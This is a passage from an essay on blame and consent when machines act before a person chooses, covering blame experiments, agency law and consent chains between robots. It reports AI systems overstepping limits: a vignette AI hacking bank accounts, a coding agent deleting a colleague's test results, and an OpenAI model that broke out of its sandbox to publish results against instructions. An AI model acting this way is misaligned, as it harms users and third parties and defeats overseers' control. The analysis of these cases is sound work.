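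Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow that a system can be under meaningful human control even if it does not always track its operator's reasons, as long as it tracks the relevant reasons of others, such as its designers or a legislature. In the earlier example, an employer's software accepts every invitation for which an employee has a free slot. The software tracks the employer's reasons, and the manager who installed it understands what it does and is ready to answer for it. Although the software pre-empts the employee every time, both conditions are arguably met and there is no responsibility gap.

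One could insist that the relevant reasons for this decision are hers. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account permits this, since they treat the choice of relevant reasons as a moral question to be argued case by case. But even an assistant that tracked her reasons perfectly, and accepted exactly the meetings she would have accepted, would still act before she had chosen. Whether it wrongs her by acting first depends on what she has agreed to.

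## Whom people blame when a person and a machine share a task

The colleague who lost his test results will probably blame somebody long before anyone has worked out who is at fault. Psychologists' findings about whom people blame don't settle that question, but they matter to the developer because managers and juries judge largely by ordinary intuition.

Most experiments on blame use a *vignette*, a short story about a harm. Participants rate how much each party caused the harm and how much it is to blame, usually from 0 to 100. The parties' ratings don't have to add up to 100, so participants can blame one party more without blaming another less.

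### A harmless goal and illegal means

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave 50 people a story in which a man, Henry Brown, asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly". He doesn't mention crime. The AI compares options and then hacks hundreds of bank accounts, costing the bank and its clients millions of dollars.

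On average, participants rated the AI 80 for causing the loss and 78 for blame, compared with 42 and 45 for Henry. They also thought the AI was better able to foresee the harm (68 versus 38).

A second study varied how much the AI did by itself. When Henry told it to get the money by hacking the bank, participants blamed him far more than the AI (87 versus 47). In another version, Henry only mentioned that he wanted funds for a political campaign, and the AI set itself the goal of getting money. The ratings were almost the same as when Henry had asked for money and left the method open. Participants seem to have based blame on who chose the crime, and hardly at all on who first set the goal.

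Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so that the AI gave Henry the instruction and he hacked the bank. The table shows the average blame ratings.

| Story | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The human asks for money, and the AI decides to hack | 50 | 74 |
| The AI asks for money, and the human decides to hack | 94 | 26 |
| The human orders the hack, and the AI carries it out | 87 | 47 |
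| The AI orders the hack, and the human carries it out | 87 | 57 |

When one party only asked for money and the other decided to hack the bank, participants put more blame on the one that made the decision, whether it was a human or an AI. But they blamed a human 20 to 24 points more than an AI for playing the same part. A human who decided to hack the bank got a blame rating of 94, compared with 74 for an AI, and a human who only asked for money got 50, compared with 26 for an AI. In the original story, participants still blamed the AI more than Henry because deciding to hack the bank added more blame than being human did.

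When both parties knowingly took part in the crime, participants blamed the human more, whichever role the human had. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people think a human can refuse an order, while an AI has little freedom to disobey one. This is plausible, but they did not measure how much control participants thought each party had.

The developer who asked for a repaired build is in roughly Henry's original position. If people think the coding agent decided on its own to delete the folder, they will probably blame it more than her, but she is unlikely to escape blame. In *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), an interview study based on scenarios, participants also found fault with the person using the AI. Many asked why the user hadn't shut it down and tried another one. Participants who knew more about AI often blamed the user for giving unclear instructions.

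### The developer's share

In a fourth study, Carro and Lagnado added the company that had developed the AI. In one version, Henry again asked only for money and went grocery shopping while the AI worked, and the company had skipped security tests that could have revealed the danger. Participants rated the company's blame at 82, the AI's at 68 and Henry's at 36. In another, Henry ordered the hack and the company had ignored worrying test results. Participants then rated Henry's blame at 88, the company's at 78 and the AI's at 49.

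Carro and Lagnado conclude that introducing the company reduces the blame people put on the user but not the blame they put on the AI. Henry's blame rating falls from 50 to 36. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the story that produced the 50 also included his political campaign, which the story with the company leaves out. The first study left out the campaign too, and his rating there was 45. A fall from 45 to 36 could easily be chance in groups of this size.

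The extra party can also be a machine. In a fifth study, the story left out the company and described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. Henry's blame was only 28.

The high rating for the company is more secure, and Carro and Lagnado think it counts against the idea of a responsibility gap. It does show that people readily find a human to blame. But gap theorists claim that sometimes nobody *deserves* the blame, and these stories can't test that claim because the company in them was plainly negligent.

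Blaming someone is different from deciding that they should pay. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) cites a study in which respondents held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines, but expected developers to pay more.

### Cars in which driver and machine can correct each other

An earlier set of experiments is closer to the braking car. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine et al., 2020) describes cars with a main driver and a second driver who corrects the main driver's errors. Either driver could be a person or a machine. Toyota's Guardian system, for example, can take over from a human driver in an emergency, while Tesla's Autopilot does most of the driving and relies on a person to correct it.

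A pedestrian dies in every story. In a *bad intervention*, the main driver is on a safe course and the second driver swerves into the pedestrian. In a *missed intervention*, the main driver is heading for the pedestrian and the second driver fails to swerve away. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), a preprint of the work, gives the averages from the first study, which had 786 participants. The averages combine ratings for blame and causation.

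| Main driver, second driver | Bad intervention: main / second | Missed intervention: main / second |
|---|---|---|
| Person, machine | 19 / 84 | 78 / 53 |
| Machine, person | 16 / 87 | 57 / 73 |
| Person, person | 21 / 84 | 74 / 74 |
| Machine, machine | 22 / 81 | 68 / 69 |

After a bad intervention, participants blamed whoever had swerved, about equally whether it was a person or a machine. After a missed intervention, they blamed both drivers equally if both were people or both were machines, but when a person and a machine shared the car, they blamed the machine less. They had rated the machine as equally competent, so lower expectations don't explain the difference.

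The size of this difference is uncertain. On a 100-point scale, it was about 17 points in the first two studies, 11 points when 375 people read what looked like a newspaper article about the crash, and only 2.6 points in a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans. This last difference is very small, though unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.003).

These findings suggest that if an automatic brake stops a car for a plastic bag and somebody dies as a result, people will blame the car or its maker. Awad and Levine worry that a driver who sees her car make a mistake could decide not to correct it, because she expects the machine to get the blame.

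### What later studies found

Not all later results support the finding that people blame the machine less, but *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) does. In four studies, 1,801 participants read about a morally serious mistake by a team in which it was unclear who was responsible. They held a human member more responsible when her teammate was an AI than when it was another human. They did so even when they imagined being that person, although they held themselves less responsible than they held somebody else.

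*Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) reports three studies in which 628 participants judged stories about driving, medicine and military decisions. In each story, a human and a machine acted independently. Participants blamed whichever had violated a norm, regardless of whether it was the human or the machine.

People may judge a human more harshly partly because she was supposed to be supervising the machine. This can't be the whole explanation, because Awad and Levine's participants also blamed the human more when the machine was supposed to correct her.

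Other studies found that people blame machines more than humans. *Road rage against the machine* (2025) found that people blame machine drivers more than human drivers for identical harm. *Public trust and blame attribution in human-AI interactions* (Mei, Cannon and colleagues, 2025) compared driving with air traffic control. Awad was one of the researchers, but Carro and Lagnado report that people in this study blamed automated vehicles more than humans.

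*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* points out that some of the disagreement may come from different comparisons. People might blame a machine more than a human when each drives alone, but blame the machine less when it shares the car with a human who also made a mistake.

In all these experiments, participants judged events that had not happened to them. In *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*, Kawai, Miyake and colleagues (2023) instead had 48 people play a game for money against a human, a robot and a computer. Each player chose between taking more and giving way, without seeing the other's choice. The researchers led participants to expect more money than they would get, then asked who had caused the disappointing result and who was responsible for it. The answers did not differ significantly between the three opponents. This is some evidence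 that people don't automatically blame a machine more than a person when they lose out themselves, but the sample was small and a poor payout is much less serious than a death.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who is blamed when a complex system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the human nearest to the failure takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

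One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand with unreliable readings, and they let the aircraft stall. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on lessons from earlier disasters, quotes Elish's argument that the autopilot did not malfunction in any way that its certification process recognised, which left the pilot as the only possible malfunction. The pilots did make serious mistakes, but Elish objects to explanations that consider only those mistakes and ignore the system that put the pilots in that position.

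The public reacted similarly to the first fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot, in 2016. Neither the driver nor the car braked for a lorry. Awad and Levine describe how the press turned its attention to the driver, amid a rumour that he had been watching a Harry Potter film. Investigators found no evidence for the rumour.

Experiments support the claim that people blame a human who had little control. TU Delft's *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* describes a study by Niek Beckers and colleagues in which participants put most of the blame on the driver, even though they recognised that the automation had made her less able to avoid the crash. In Awad and colleagues' second study, participants gave even the occupant of a fully automated car about 30 out of 100 for blame. This is weaker evidence, because they also gave 36 to the makers of an ordinary car whose driver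 failed to avoid a pedestrian. They may have been reluctant to give anyone a zero.

The idea that the human absorbs the machine's share of the blame has less support, and the evidence is mixed. In the first study of shared cars, a machine that missed its chance to prevent the crash was rated 68 or 69 when paired with another machine, but only 53 or 57 when paired with a person. The person was rated 78 or 73 when paired with a machine, compared with 74 when paired with another person. Participants blamed the machine less without clearly blaming the human more. The 2026 team studies, however, did find that the human gets more of the responsibility.

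People sometimes blame the maker too. When Henry had only asked for money, Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed the negligent company more than anyone else, but they knew from the start what it had done wrong. After a real crash, the public may hear about the driver's behaviour months before anyone has examined the company's tests, which could make a moral crumple zone more likely.

### Machines that act before the person has chosen

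None of these experiments isolates the case where a machine acts before a person chooses. Henry's AI hacks the bank without asking him, but the story leaves unclear whether he expected to approve the method. In a bad intervention, the human driver is already keeping the car on a safe course, so the machine overrides a choice she has already made. In a missed intervention, the machine fails to act.

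The closest test is *Don't blame me* (2026), in which 274 people supervised a simulated autonomous drone through ten critical situations. Each situation had six possible responses, and an AI system left participants with all six, four, two or only one. When it leaves only one, the system has in effect decided before the supervisor can choose, but it has restricted her options rather than acted in her place. The study examined how responsible the supervisors felt, which may differ from how much others would blame them.

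A direct test would keep the machine's act and the harm the same and vary only what the person had decided. For example, every participant could read that the coding agent deleted the folder over lunch. Some would learn that the developer was still deciding whether to keep it, others that she had already decided to delete it, and others that she had left such decisions to the agent. The same design could test credit by having the agent save the folder from a failing disk. Researchers have studied credit much less than blame, though Kawai and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which people gave a robot more credit and more blame when it behaved autonomously.

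Existing results suggest different answers about how much people would blame the undecided developer. In Carro and Lagnado's experiments, people put less blame on a user who had not chosen the harmful act, so they should blame her less too. But the 2026 team studies suggest that people would still give her more of the responsibility than if a human colleague had deleted the folder.

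## Whether a person can consent to an act that comes before the choice

Agreeing to use a machine is not obviously the same as agreeing to everything it does, and it is even less obvious that anybody can agree to an act that comes before she has chosen. The colleague who lost his test results may tell the developer that she agreed to what the coding agent did by giving it access to her files. A friend may tell the calendar's owner that she agreed to what the assistant did by switching it on. If they are right, neither woman can complain that the machine acted too soon.

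### What valid consent requires

The owner's permission makes the difference between borrowing a bicycle and stealing it. Writers on medicine, law and data protection mostly agree on what makes permission valid. The person giving it must be competent to decide, know the facts that matter, and agree without pressure or trickery. It must be clear what she has agreed to, and she must be able to withdraw. European data protection law, as Haklidir notes, requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and lets people withdraw it at any time.

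Singh (2022), in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, complains that AI researchers rely on consent without analysing it. Analysing it is difficult partly because philosophers have long disagreed about what consent is. Some think it is a choice in a person's mind, but then it is hard to see how a private thought could give anybody else permission. Others think it is a communication, such as a nod or a signature, but then the calendar's owner would consent by accident if she hit "Always accept" while trying to close the window.

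Singh's solution, which draws on Jürgen Habermas's theory of communication, is to require consent to meet three standards at once. First, the communication must be observable and free of coercion. Second, the person must be mentally fit, pay attention, intend to consent and have true beliefs about the relevant facts. Third, the social setting must permit the consent, which means that no rule, such as an age limit, forbids it and that whoever receives it neither dominates nor misleads the person. The owner's slip meets the standard for communication but not the one for state of mind.

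Singh also borrows a distinction from the philosopher Larry Alexander. Someone who causes harm by acting without a person's real consent does wrong, but he is culpable only if he did not believe that she had consented. The assistant's makers may therefore wrong the owner without being culpable when their program acts on her accidental press of a button. It is hard to excuse them, though, if they put the button where people keep hitting it by mistake.

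Much software fails these standards when it asks for consent. Under the doctrine of "notice and choice", which Alan Westin made influential in 1967, a company tells people what it will do with their information and asks them to agree. Singh points out that people accept whatever terms appear, because they can't negotiate them or work out the consequences. The owner pressed "Agree" when she installed the assistant, but that is weak evidence that she wanted it to answer her friends.

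### The argument that pre-emption excludes consent

Even a careful owner who reads every page of the settings faces a more basic objection:

1. Consent must come before the act it permits.
2. It must cover this act, as the person understands it.
3. A person whose choice a machine pre-empts has not considered this act.
4. So she has not consented to it.

The first premise is hard to deny, because permission is supposed to settle what someone may do at the time he does it. But the premise doesn't limit how early the consent can come. It could come months before the act, when the invitation doesn't exist yet.

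The second premise is ambiguous. A patient who agrees to have her appendix out has consented to each cut without picturing any of them. She understands the kind of thing the surgeon will do, and that seems to be enough. A similar rule holds in *agency law*, which covers an *agent* who acts on behalf of another person, the *principal*, and under her control. (This legal sense of "agency" is narrower than the philosophical one.) According to the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, a principal can excuse conduct that would otherwise be disloyal by consenting either to a specific act or to acts of a specified type that she could reasonably expect in the ordinary course of things. The agent must tell her the material facts, but she can consent without them if she has shown that she doesn't wish to know them.

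These rules apply to software only by analogy. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) says that an AI agent is not an agent in law. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, regard such programs as tools and use agency law as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet. Agency law is useful here in roughly the same way, as a long record of what can go wrong when one party acts for another.

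The third premise conflates deciding with considering. A pre-empted person has not decided, but she may have thought about the matter, including the possibility that somebody else will act before she makes up her mind. Suppose a woman in a restaurant tells her friend, "If the waiter comes while I'm still reading, order me something." The waiter comes while she is still reading, and the friend orders her the soup. He has made a choice that was hers before she could make it, but she has no grounds for complaint because she asked him to.

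She kept the decision and permitted her friend to make it if she was slow. She was free to choose until the waiter came, and if she had said "the fish", he would have been wrong to order soup. This counts against the reply that he pre-empted nobody because she had already handed the decision over.

The argument therefore fails as a general proof. If consent must cover the particular act in detail, the second premise is false, as the surgery shows. If it need only cover the type of act, the third premise is false in cases like the restaurant. The argument does show that consenting to pre-emption is different from choosing the result, since the woman agreed to be given something but never chose soup. It also shows that the permission must cover acting before the person decides. Someone who has agreed only to receive help with her calendar has not agreed to that.

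### Permission given in advance

*Specific consent* is consent to one act. The owner might tell her assistant, "If I haven't answered Maria by five, accept." Her consent is valid if she knows the important facts about the invitation, such as that it clashes with her daughter's concert. The assistant may then accept at five, even if she is still undecided, but not at four. If Maria moves the meeting to Sunday before five, the permission no longer applies.

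Standing consent covers a class of acts, as in the rule "accept any meeting with my team during working hours". *Delegation Rights* (2026), which concerns programs that act inside a person's online accounts, proposes that such permission be explicit, limited to a task and revocable, so that agreeing to one workflow does not become general permission. If the owner's rule meets these conditions, the assistant may accept a team meeting on Tuesday at ten. She hasn't chosen that meeting, but she foresaw meetings of that kind and could have excluded them.

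The weakness of standing consent is that it may outlast the reason for giving it. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) describes the traditional pattern, in which a person consents to an action, someone performs it, and the consent is used up. A standing permission remains in force after each use. The American Law Institute deals with this by judging an agent's authority at the moment he acts. He must reasonably believe, from what the principal has conveyed to him, that she wishes him to do it, and his authority ends when he should conclude from the circumstances that she no longer would. Under this test, an assistant with permission to accept a certain sender's invitations loses that permission when the project they relate to ends, provided it has some way of finding out.

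A machine's speed also limits when a person can withdraw consent. If the assistant replies to an invitation within a second, the owner has no time to read it and withdraw her permission first, so she has to withdraw it before the invitation arrives. To do that, she must at least remember that the permission exists. If she set the rule two years ago and has forgotten it, she can't revoke it in practice, even though she still has the formal power to do so.

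*Tacit consent* is agreement expressed by silence or conduct. When a chairman asks whether anyone objects and nobody speaks, the members have agreed, because they all know that silence counts as agreement and any of them could easily have spoken. Without those conditions, silence or conduct doesn't show agreement. John Locke held that people tacitly consent to a government by living under it. Singh reports Hanna Pitkin's objection that this treats people who never consented exactly like those who did. An assistant that counts continued use of the software as consent has the same defect.

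An owner tacitly consents if she knowingly lets a veto window run out, but not if she never opened the assistant's note. Past silence is harder to interpret. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* suggests that an AI agent might gain implied authority when its user has repeatedly let it do a category of tasks without intervening. That seems fair if she noticed what it was doing, but a user who doesn't complain as her calendar fills up may not have looked at it. *The Axiom of Consent* (2026) warns against inferring authorisation from an absence of friction.

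### What the owner would have said

Doctors who treat an unconscious patient rely on *presumed consent*, the belief that she would agree if they could ask her. It justifies acting when nobody can ask the person in time, waiting would do serious harm, and there is good evidence of what she would want. Automatic emergency braking fits these conditions well, because nobody can ask a driver anything in half a second and almost every driver would rather stop than hit a pedestrian. The pedestrian's claim not to be run over also justifies the braking, whatever the driver would have said.

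The calendar assistant can rarely use this justification, because its owner usually has time to answer and can be reached by phone. Even if the assistant is nearly certain that she would accept, it has no excuse for not asking when asking is easy. It might be justified in booking the last place at a hearing she has wanted to attend for months if registration closes in ten minutes and she is on a plane. Haklidir asks a related question about whether a person implicitly consents when a robot infers her goals and acts unasked. She does not, because the inference is only a prediction about her, and she did nothing to express agreement. A good prediction can make the act reasonable in an emergency, but it does not mean that she permitted it.

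*Hypothetical consent* is further removed from the actual person than presumed consent, because it concerns what she would agree to under better conditions, such as being fully informed and calm. Suppose the owner receives a dull lunch invitation from someone who, unknown to her, is about to offer her a job. Presumed consent counts against accepting, because she would refuse as things are, but hypothetical consent counts in favour, because she would accept at once if she knew about the job.

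Ronald Dworkin argued in 1973 that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. If a man would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, before discovering its value, nobody can make him sell it at that price on Wednesday. John Rawls and other political philosophers use hypothetical agreement to test whether principles are fair, not to authorise an act towards a particular person. The assistant may not accept the lunch on the basis of hypothetical agreement. If it has the information about the job, the obvious course is to tell her.

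### Binding a later self

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him if he begs to be let go. Ethicists call advance instructions of this kind *Ulysses contracts*. A woman with bipolar disorder might, while she is well, authorise her doctors to treat her in a future manic episode even if she refuses. Unlike an ordinary advance directive, which applies when the patient can't speak for herself, a Ulysses contract is meant to be followed even while she is objecting.

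A person who accepts drinks every Friday and regrets it every Saturday might tell the assistant that manages her calendar to decline Friday invitations as soon as they arrive, and not to let her change this rule on a Friday. If the assistant declines an invitation while she is still wavering, it acts before she chooses, but with her full consent, because she asked it to do this. The problem arises if she tries to cancel the rule that afternoon and the assistant refuses. It is then overriding a choice she has made, and she can no longer withdraw her consent.

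The case for holding her to the rule is that she made it with a clear head, predicted this very request, and asked the assistant to disregard it. If nobody may hold her to such a rule, she loses one of the few tools people have against their own weaknesses. But her Friday self has to live with the result, and may know something her earlier self did not, such as that the drinks are a farewell for a friend who is moving abroad. A machine that follows the contract strictly will disregard this good reason just as it would an excuse.

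Much depends on whether the person is still competent. Under the Restatement, a written document can make an agent's authority survive the principal's loss of capacity. But while the principal has capacity, she can normally revoke that authority even if she agreed not to. The main exceptions protect somebody else's interest, such as a lender's security. By analogy, the patient's contract could bind her during an episode that takes away her competence, but the owner's could not bind her on Friday, because wanting a drink does not make anyone incompetent. The owner could still ask for her cancellation to take effect after half an hour, which would give a passing impulse time to fade without making her earlier decision final.

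### Approval after the act

Suppose the assistant, without permission, books a meeting with a consultant who charges $200 an hour. The owner discovers the booking the next morning and writes to the consultant, "See you on Thursday." This is *retrospective consent*. Its legal form is *ratification*, in which a person approves an unauthorised act afterwards and it is treated as if it had been authorised. If the rules of ratification apply to her assistant, she owes the fee as though she had ordered the booking herself.

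Ratification has strict conditions. A Ninth Circuit model jury instruction, *Ratification*, requires a conscious decision to approve the act, with full knowledge of the relevant events. The approval must also concern that act. DeMott, in *Ratification*, describes a man injured in a car accident whose lawyer settled his claim for $25,000 without authority and ran off with the money. A state bar fund paid the client the same amount. The other motorist's insurer argued that the client had ratified the settlement by accepting this payment. The court refused to treat this as clear ratification, since nothing the client signed mentioned approving the lawyer's actions.

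A person can approve an act without saying so. Under Louisiana's civil code, in *Ratification* (1984), a person tacitly ratifies an obligation if she knows that someone incurred it for her without authority and then accepts the benefit. This rule would probably cover the owner who turns up on Thursday knowing how the booking was made.

It is less clear whether software can perform an act that its user could ratify. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third of Agency* (2018) reports a case about an unlawful advertising text. The court held that companies could not ratify the act of a marketing firm that was not their agent and did not claim to be. If an AI agent is only a tool, a court might hold that a booking made with it was the owner's from the start, or that no booking was ever made. Frankfurt Kurnit nevertheless expects ratification to matter for AI agents.

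Whatever its legal effect, later approval does not show that the act was permissible when the assistant did it. The phrase "as if" in the definition implies that authority was missing. If approval on Tuesday made Monday's booking permissible on Monday, nobody could have known on Monday whether the assistant was allowed to make it. Two assistants could make the same booking on the same evidence, and only one would have acted with permission, because its owner was in a better mood the next day.

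People also approve things for reasons that have little to do with endorsing them. DeMott discusses a principal whose agent lent out her money without authority. When the borrower goes bankrupt, she files a claim for the debt. She is treating the loan as hers, but only to recover what she can, and under American law this does not count as forgiving the agent. The calendar's owner may likewise keep the appointment because the consultant charges for late cancellations.

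A friend who throws a surprise party acts well if he has good reason beforehand to think the host will be pleased. Her delight confirms his judgement, but it doesn't make the act right after the fact. If she had hated parties and unexpectedly enjoyed this one, he would merely have been lucky. Surprise parties therefore seem to be a counterexample to the view that later consent can't justify an earlier act, but they are consistent with it.

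Later approval still has moral effects. The owner can waive her complaint, forgive the mistake, or give standing consent for the next such booking. None of these changes what happened on Monday, which is one reason to keep the record intact. The *Mandato* design (2026) does this by logging later approval as a new entry and never editing the old one.

### Permission to do a task and permission to decide

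Most disputes about early acts will be about how far a permission that was actually given extends. The developer did consent to something when she asked the coding agent to repair the build.

Desai and Riedl describe a human assistant whose employer hands him an urgent document at three in the afternoon, then picks up the phone before he can ask anything. The document must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. He sends it by a courier that charges $150, although others would have charged $100 or $75. Desai and Riedl think he probably had authority to do so, because the matter was urgent and a reasonable person in his place would have understood that the choice was his. Noam Kolt similarly argues in *Governing AI Agents* (2025) that instructions are nearly always incomplete, so an agent has to use discretion, and that the law extends its authority to acts "necessary or incidental"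 to the principal's objectives.

Someone who gives an instruction therefore hands over some of the decisions it leaves open, but not all of them. The employer let his assistant choose the courier but did not let him decide whether to reveal the document's contents to get it through a checkpoint, even if that were the only way to deliver it by nine. The developer likewise let the agent decide which lines of code to change. A reasonable helper would not think that by asking for the repair she had also let the agent decide whether to sacrifice a month of test results for a working build.

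An agent's possession of a user's credential is also not enough to show that she authorised a particular action, as *Artificial Id* (2026) warns. A homeowner who gives a house-sitter a key to water the plants hasn't agreed to a party, even though the same key makes one possible. The developer's colleague made this mistake when he said that she had agreed by giving the agent access.

*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) proposes a standard for requests that even a reasonable helper would find unclear. Suppose a user says "cancel my reservation", which implies that there is only one. The agent may act if a full search has shown that only one matches, or if it has asked her and she has chosen. It may also cancel one and then tell her about another match while she can still undo the cancellation. This last option limits the damage, but the agent still acts before she chooses, and a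 chance to object afterwards is not consent. The paper also quotes a rule that favours asking, from the American Law Institute's earlier Restatement of 1958. Under that rule, an agent who should realise that an instruction has conflicting interpretations ordinarily has no authority to act on it.

The question is simpler when a machine goes beyond an explicit limit. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed to work by itself for very long periods. The model was trying to improve the record in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a significant improvement. It had been instructed to post the results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but it followed the contest's rules, under which entrants submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code.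 It spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, the restricted environment that should have blocked outside access, and then opened a public submission.

Somebody had already decided where the results should go, so this was not a pre-emption. The researchers' instructions were also clear. They conflicted with the contest's rules, but the contest's organisers had no authority over OpenAI's model, and the word "only" left nothing to interpret. If the researchers had asked for a better record and said nothing about publishing, where to post the result would have been an open decision, and the contest's rules would have been some evidence that they wanted it on GitHub. Even then, having to break out of a sandbox to post it would have been strong evidence that they did not.

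OpenAI quickly closed the submission, which is the opposite of ratifying it. But withdrawing an act does not always undo it. Other contestants had already seen the method, and a series of record-setting entries went on to cite it.

OpenAI also observes that every step in a long run can look acceptable even when the sequence leads to a result nobody would approve. Someone who approves forty small steps one at a time, without knowing where they lead, has given specific consent to each step but may not have consented to the outcome.

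### People who never agreed

The test results belonged to the colleague, so the developer could not have consented to their deletion for him, even if she had told the agent to delete anything it found. *Delegation Rights* likewise limits a user's authorisation to the rights she already has in her account. The developer's permission would have removed her own grounds for complaint about the deletion but not his, unless their team had a rule that anyone could clear out shared folders.

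Singh gives the example of a program that posts pictures for its user, Alice. If a picture shows her with friends, her consent isn't enough, because the picture affects their privacy too. Singh says that ideally every party whom an action may affect adversely must consent to it. Taken literally, this is too demanding. When the calendar's owner declines an invitation, she disappoints the host, but she doesn't need his consent, because disappointment alone doesn't infringe any claim of his. People need to consent when an act would otherwise infringe a claim of theirs, such as a claim to their data or privacy.

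The other party to an accepted meeting has some claims. The consultant has set aside an hour because he received an acceptance. If the owner has let the assistant reply to him for months, he can reasonably believe that it has her authority. Under the Restatement's rule of *apparent authority*, a principal can be bound on that basis even if she never authorised the particular act. So the owner may feel excused because she did not consent, but the commitment may still stand.

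If apparent authority doesn't apply and the owner has to ratify the booking, the consultant is at a disadvantage. DeMott compares the power to ratify to an option, since the owner can wait to see whether a cheaper consultant turns up before she approves. American law, unlike English law, lets the consultant withdraw before she ratifies. German law lets him demand an answer and treats two weeks of silence as a refusal. A Guam statute, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *18 GCA § 20210*, forbids retroactively validating an unauthorised act to the detriment of third persons who have not consented.

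A friend may also have a claim to the owner's personal involvement. Danaher, in *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants*, discusses Michael Sandel's point that some tasks call for it. Paying someone else to write a best man's speech, for example, shows disrespect even if the speech is good. Answering an invitation to a small wedding is probably similar. Even if the owner has given valid standing consent for the assistant to accept, the couple may still feel that she never answered them.

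Bystanders have had no dealings with the machine. The lorry driver behind a car that brakes by itself never agreed to anything, and it would be absurd to seek his consent. The ordinary rule that drivers must keep a safe distance from the vehicle in front permits the braking without it.

### Consent that passes from machine to machine

A person's permission may pass through several machines before one of them acts. Haklidir imagines a resident who tells her household's main robot to "keep the house tidy". The robot assigns the kitchen to a cleaning robot, which arranges for a delivery robot to dispose of expired items. Each step is a fairly sensible reading of the one before, but most people would not think asking for a tidy house permits anyone to throw their things away.

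Haklidir calls this *consent chain degradation*. The chain may end in a *consent gap*, in which no identifiable consent, human or delegated, authorises the robot's specific act. The idea is meant to parallel the responsibility gap. Haklidir gives four reasons why consent works poorly in such chains. Physical acts are often irreversible, people change their minds over time, robots further along don't know the conditions attached to the original permission, and vague wording becomes vaguer with each interpretation.

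Haklidir combines these factors into a score between 0 and 1 to decide when a robot should go back to the person. In the worked example, a patient agrees to "daily care assistance" from a robot nurse, which delegates to a pharmacy robot, which delegates to a bedside robot. Three hours later, the bedside robot is about to give her a medicine. The table compares this with moving her pillow.

| Factor | Weight | Giving the medicine | Moving a pillow |
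|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversibility of the act | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Time since consent, as a share of 8 hours | 0.2 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Length of the chain, as a share of 5 steps | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Ambiguity of the permission | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Weighted total | | 0.495 | 0.215 |

With a threshold of 0.45, the robot must ask again before giving the medicine but may move the pillow. Haklidir presents the numbers as an illustration that needs calibrating, and a small change in the inputs can change the outcome. If the robot had arrived after one hour instead of three, the total would have been 0.445, and on the score alone it could have given the medicine without asking again. Yet those two hours hardly affect whether the patient agreed to take medicine from a robot. Because the factors are added together, a short chain or a recent conversation can also compensate for a permission that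 never covered the act.

Two separate checks in the same proposal are better founded. One compares the act with a list of what the person authorised, which in this example does not include giving medicine. The other requires fresh consent for any irreversible act, whatever its score, so the household robots would have to stop and show the resident the items before throwing them away.

The word "degradation" is also slightly misleading. The resident's permission covered the same things in the evening as in the morning, and disposal was not among them. Only the robots' information about her permission got worse along the chain. The consent itself can change only with the passage of time, because she may have changed her mind.

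An old rule of agency law bars a human agent from appointing a subagent without the principal's authority. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes an exception for purely mechanical tasks, but argues that the reason for the rule may apply more strongly to software, since an AI agent can create others faster than any principal could review them. It proposes that the person state beforehand whether the agent may delegate, and how far. Haklidir's default is that the agent may not delegate. Under both proposals, standing consent has to cover delegation explicitly.

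A withdrawal of consent also has to reach every agent the task has been passed to. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* points out that when a user revokes consent partway through a delegated task, another agent may carry on as if the consent still held. The calendar's owner might tell her assistant on Wednesday to cancel Thursday's dinner. If the assistant has already passed the arrangements to a restaurant's booking agent and the cancellation never reaches that agent, the restaurant will hold a table for her and may charge her for not coming.

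## How a machine can decide whether to act, ask or wait

When a calendar assistant receives an invitation that its owner's permission doesn't clearly cover, it can accept the invitation, ask her about it or leave it alone. The assistant's makers have to decide in advance how it will choose. Researchers in *machine ethics*, who study how to build moral principles into machines, have proposed rules that forbid some acts altogether. Computer scientists who design assistants and robots have more often programmed the machine to estimate the benefits and drawbacks of each option and choose the best one.

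### A rule against blocking other people's plans

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, treat every decision as an *action plan* of the form "if these facts hold, do this". Their principle of respect for autonomy says that an agent should not adopt a plan if rationality requires it to believe that the plan is inconsistent with another agent's ethical plan, unless the other agent has given informed consent. For a self-driving car, they apply the principle to the software's designer.

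They derive the principle from the Kantian idea that a reason for one person is a reason for anyone in the same position. Someone who blocks another person's plan for certain reasons must accept that others with those reasons may block hers, so she is in effect deciding not to do what she decides to do. They only outline this argument, and it is open to doubt because a person can coherently want others to stop her in some circumstances. The principle may be useful even if the argument fails.

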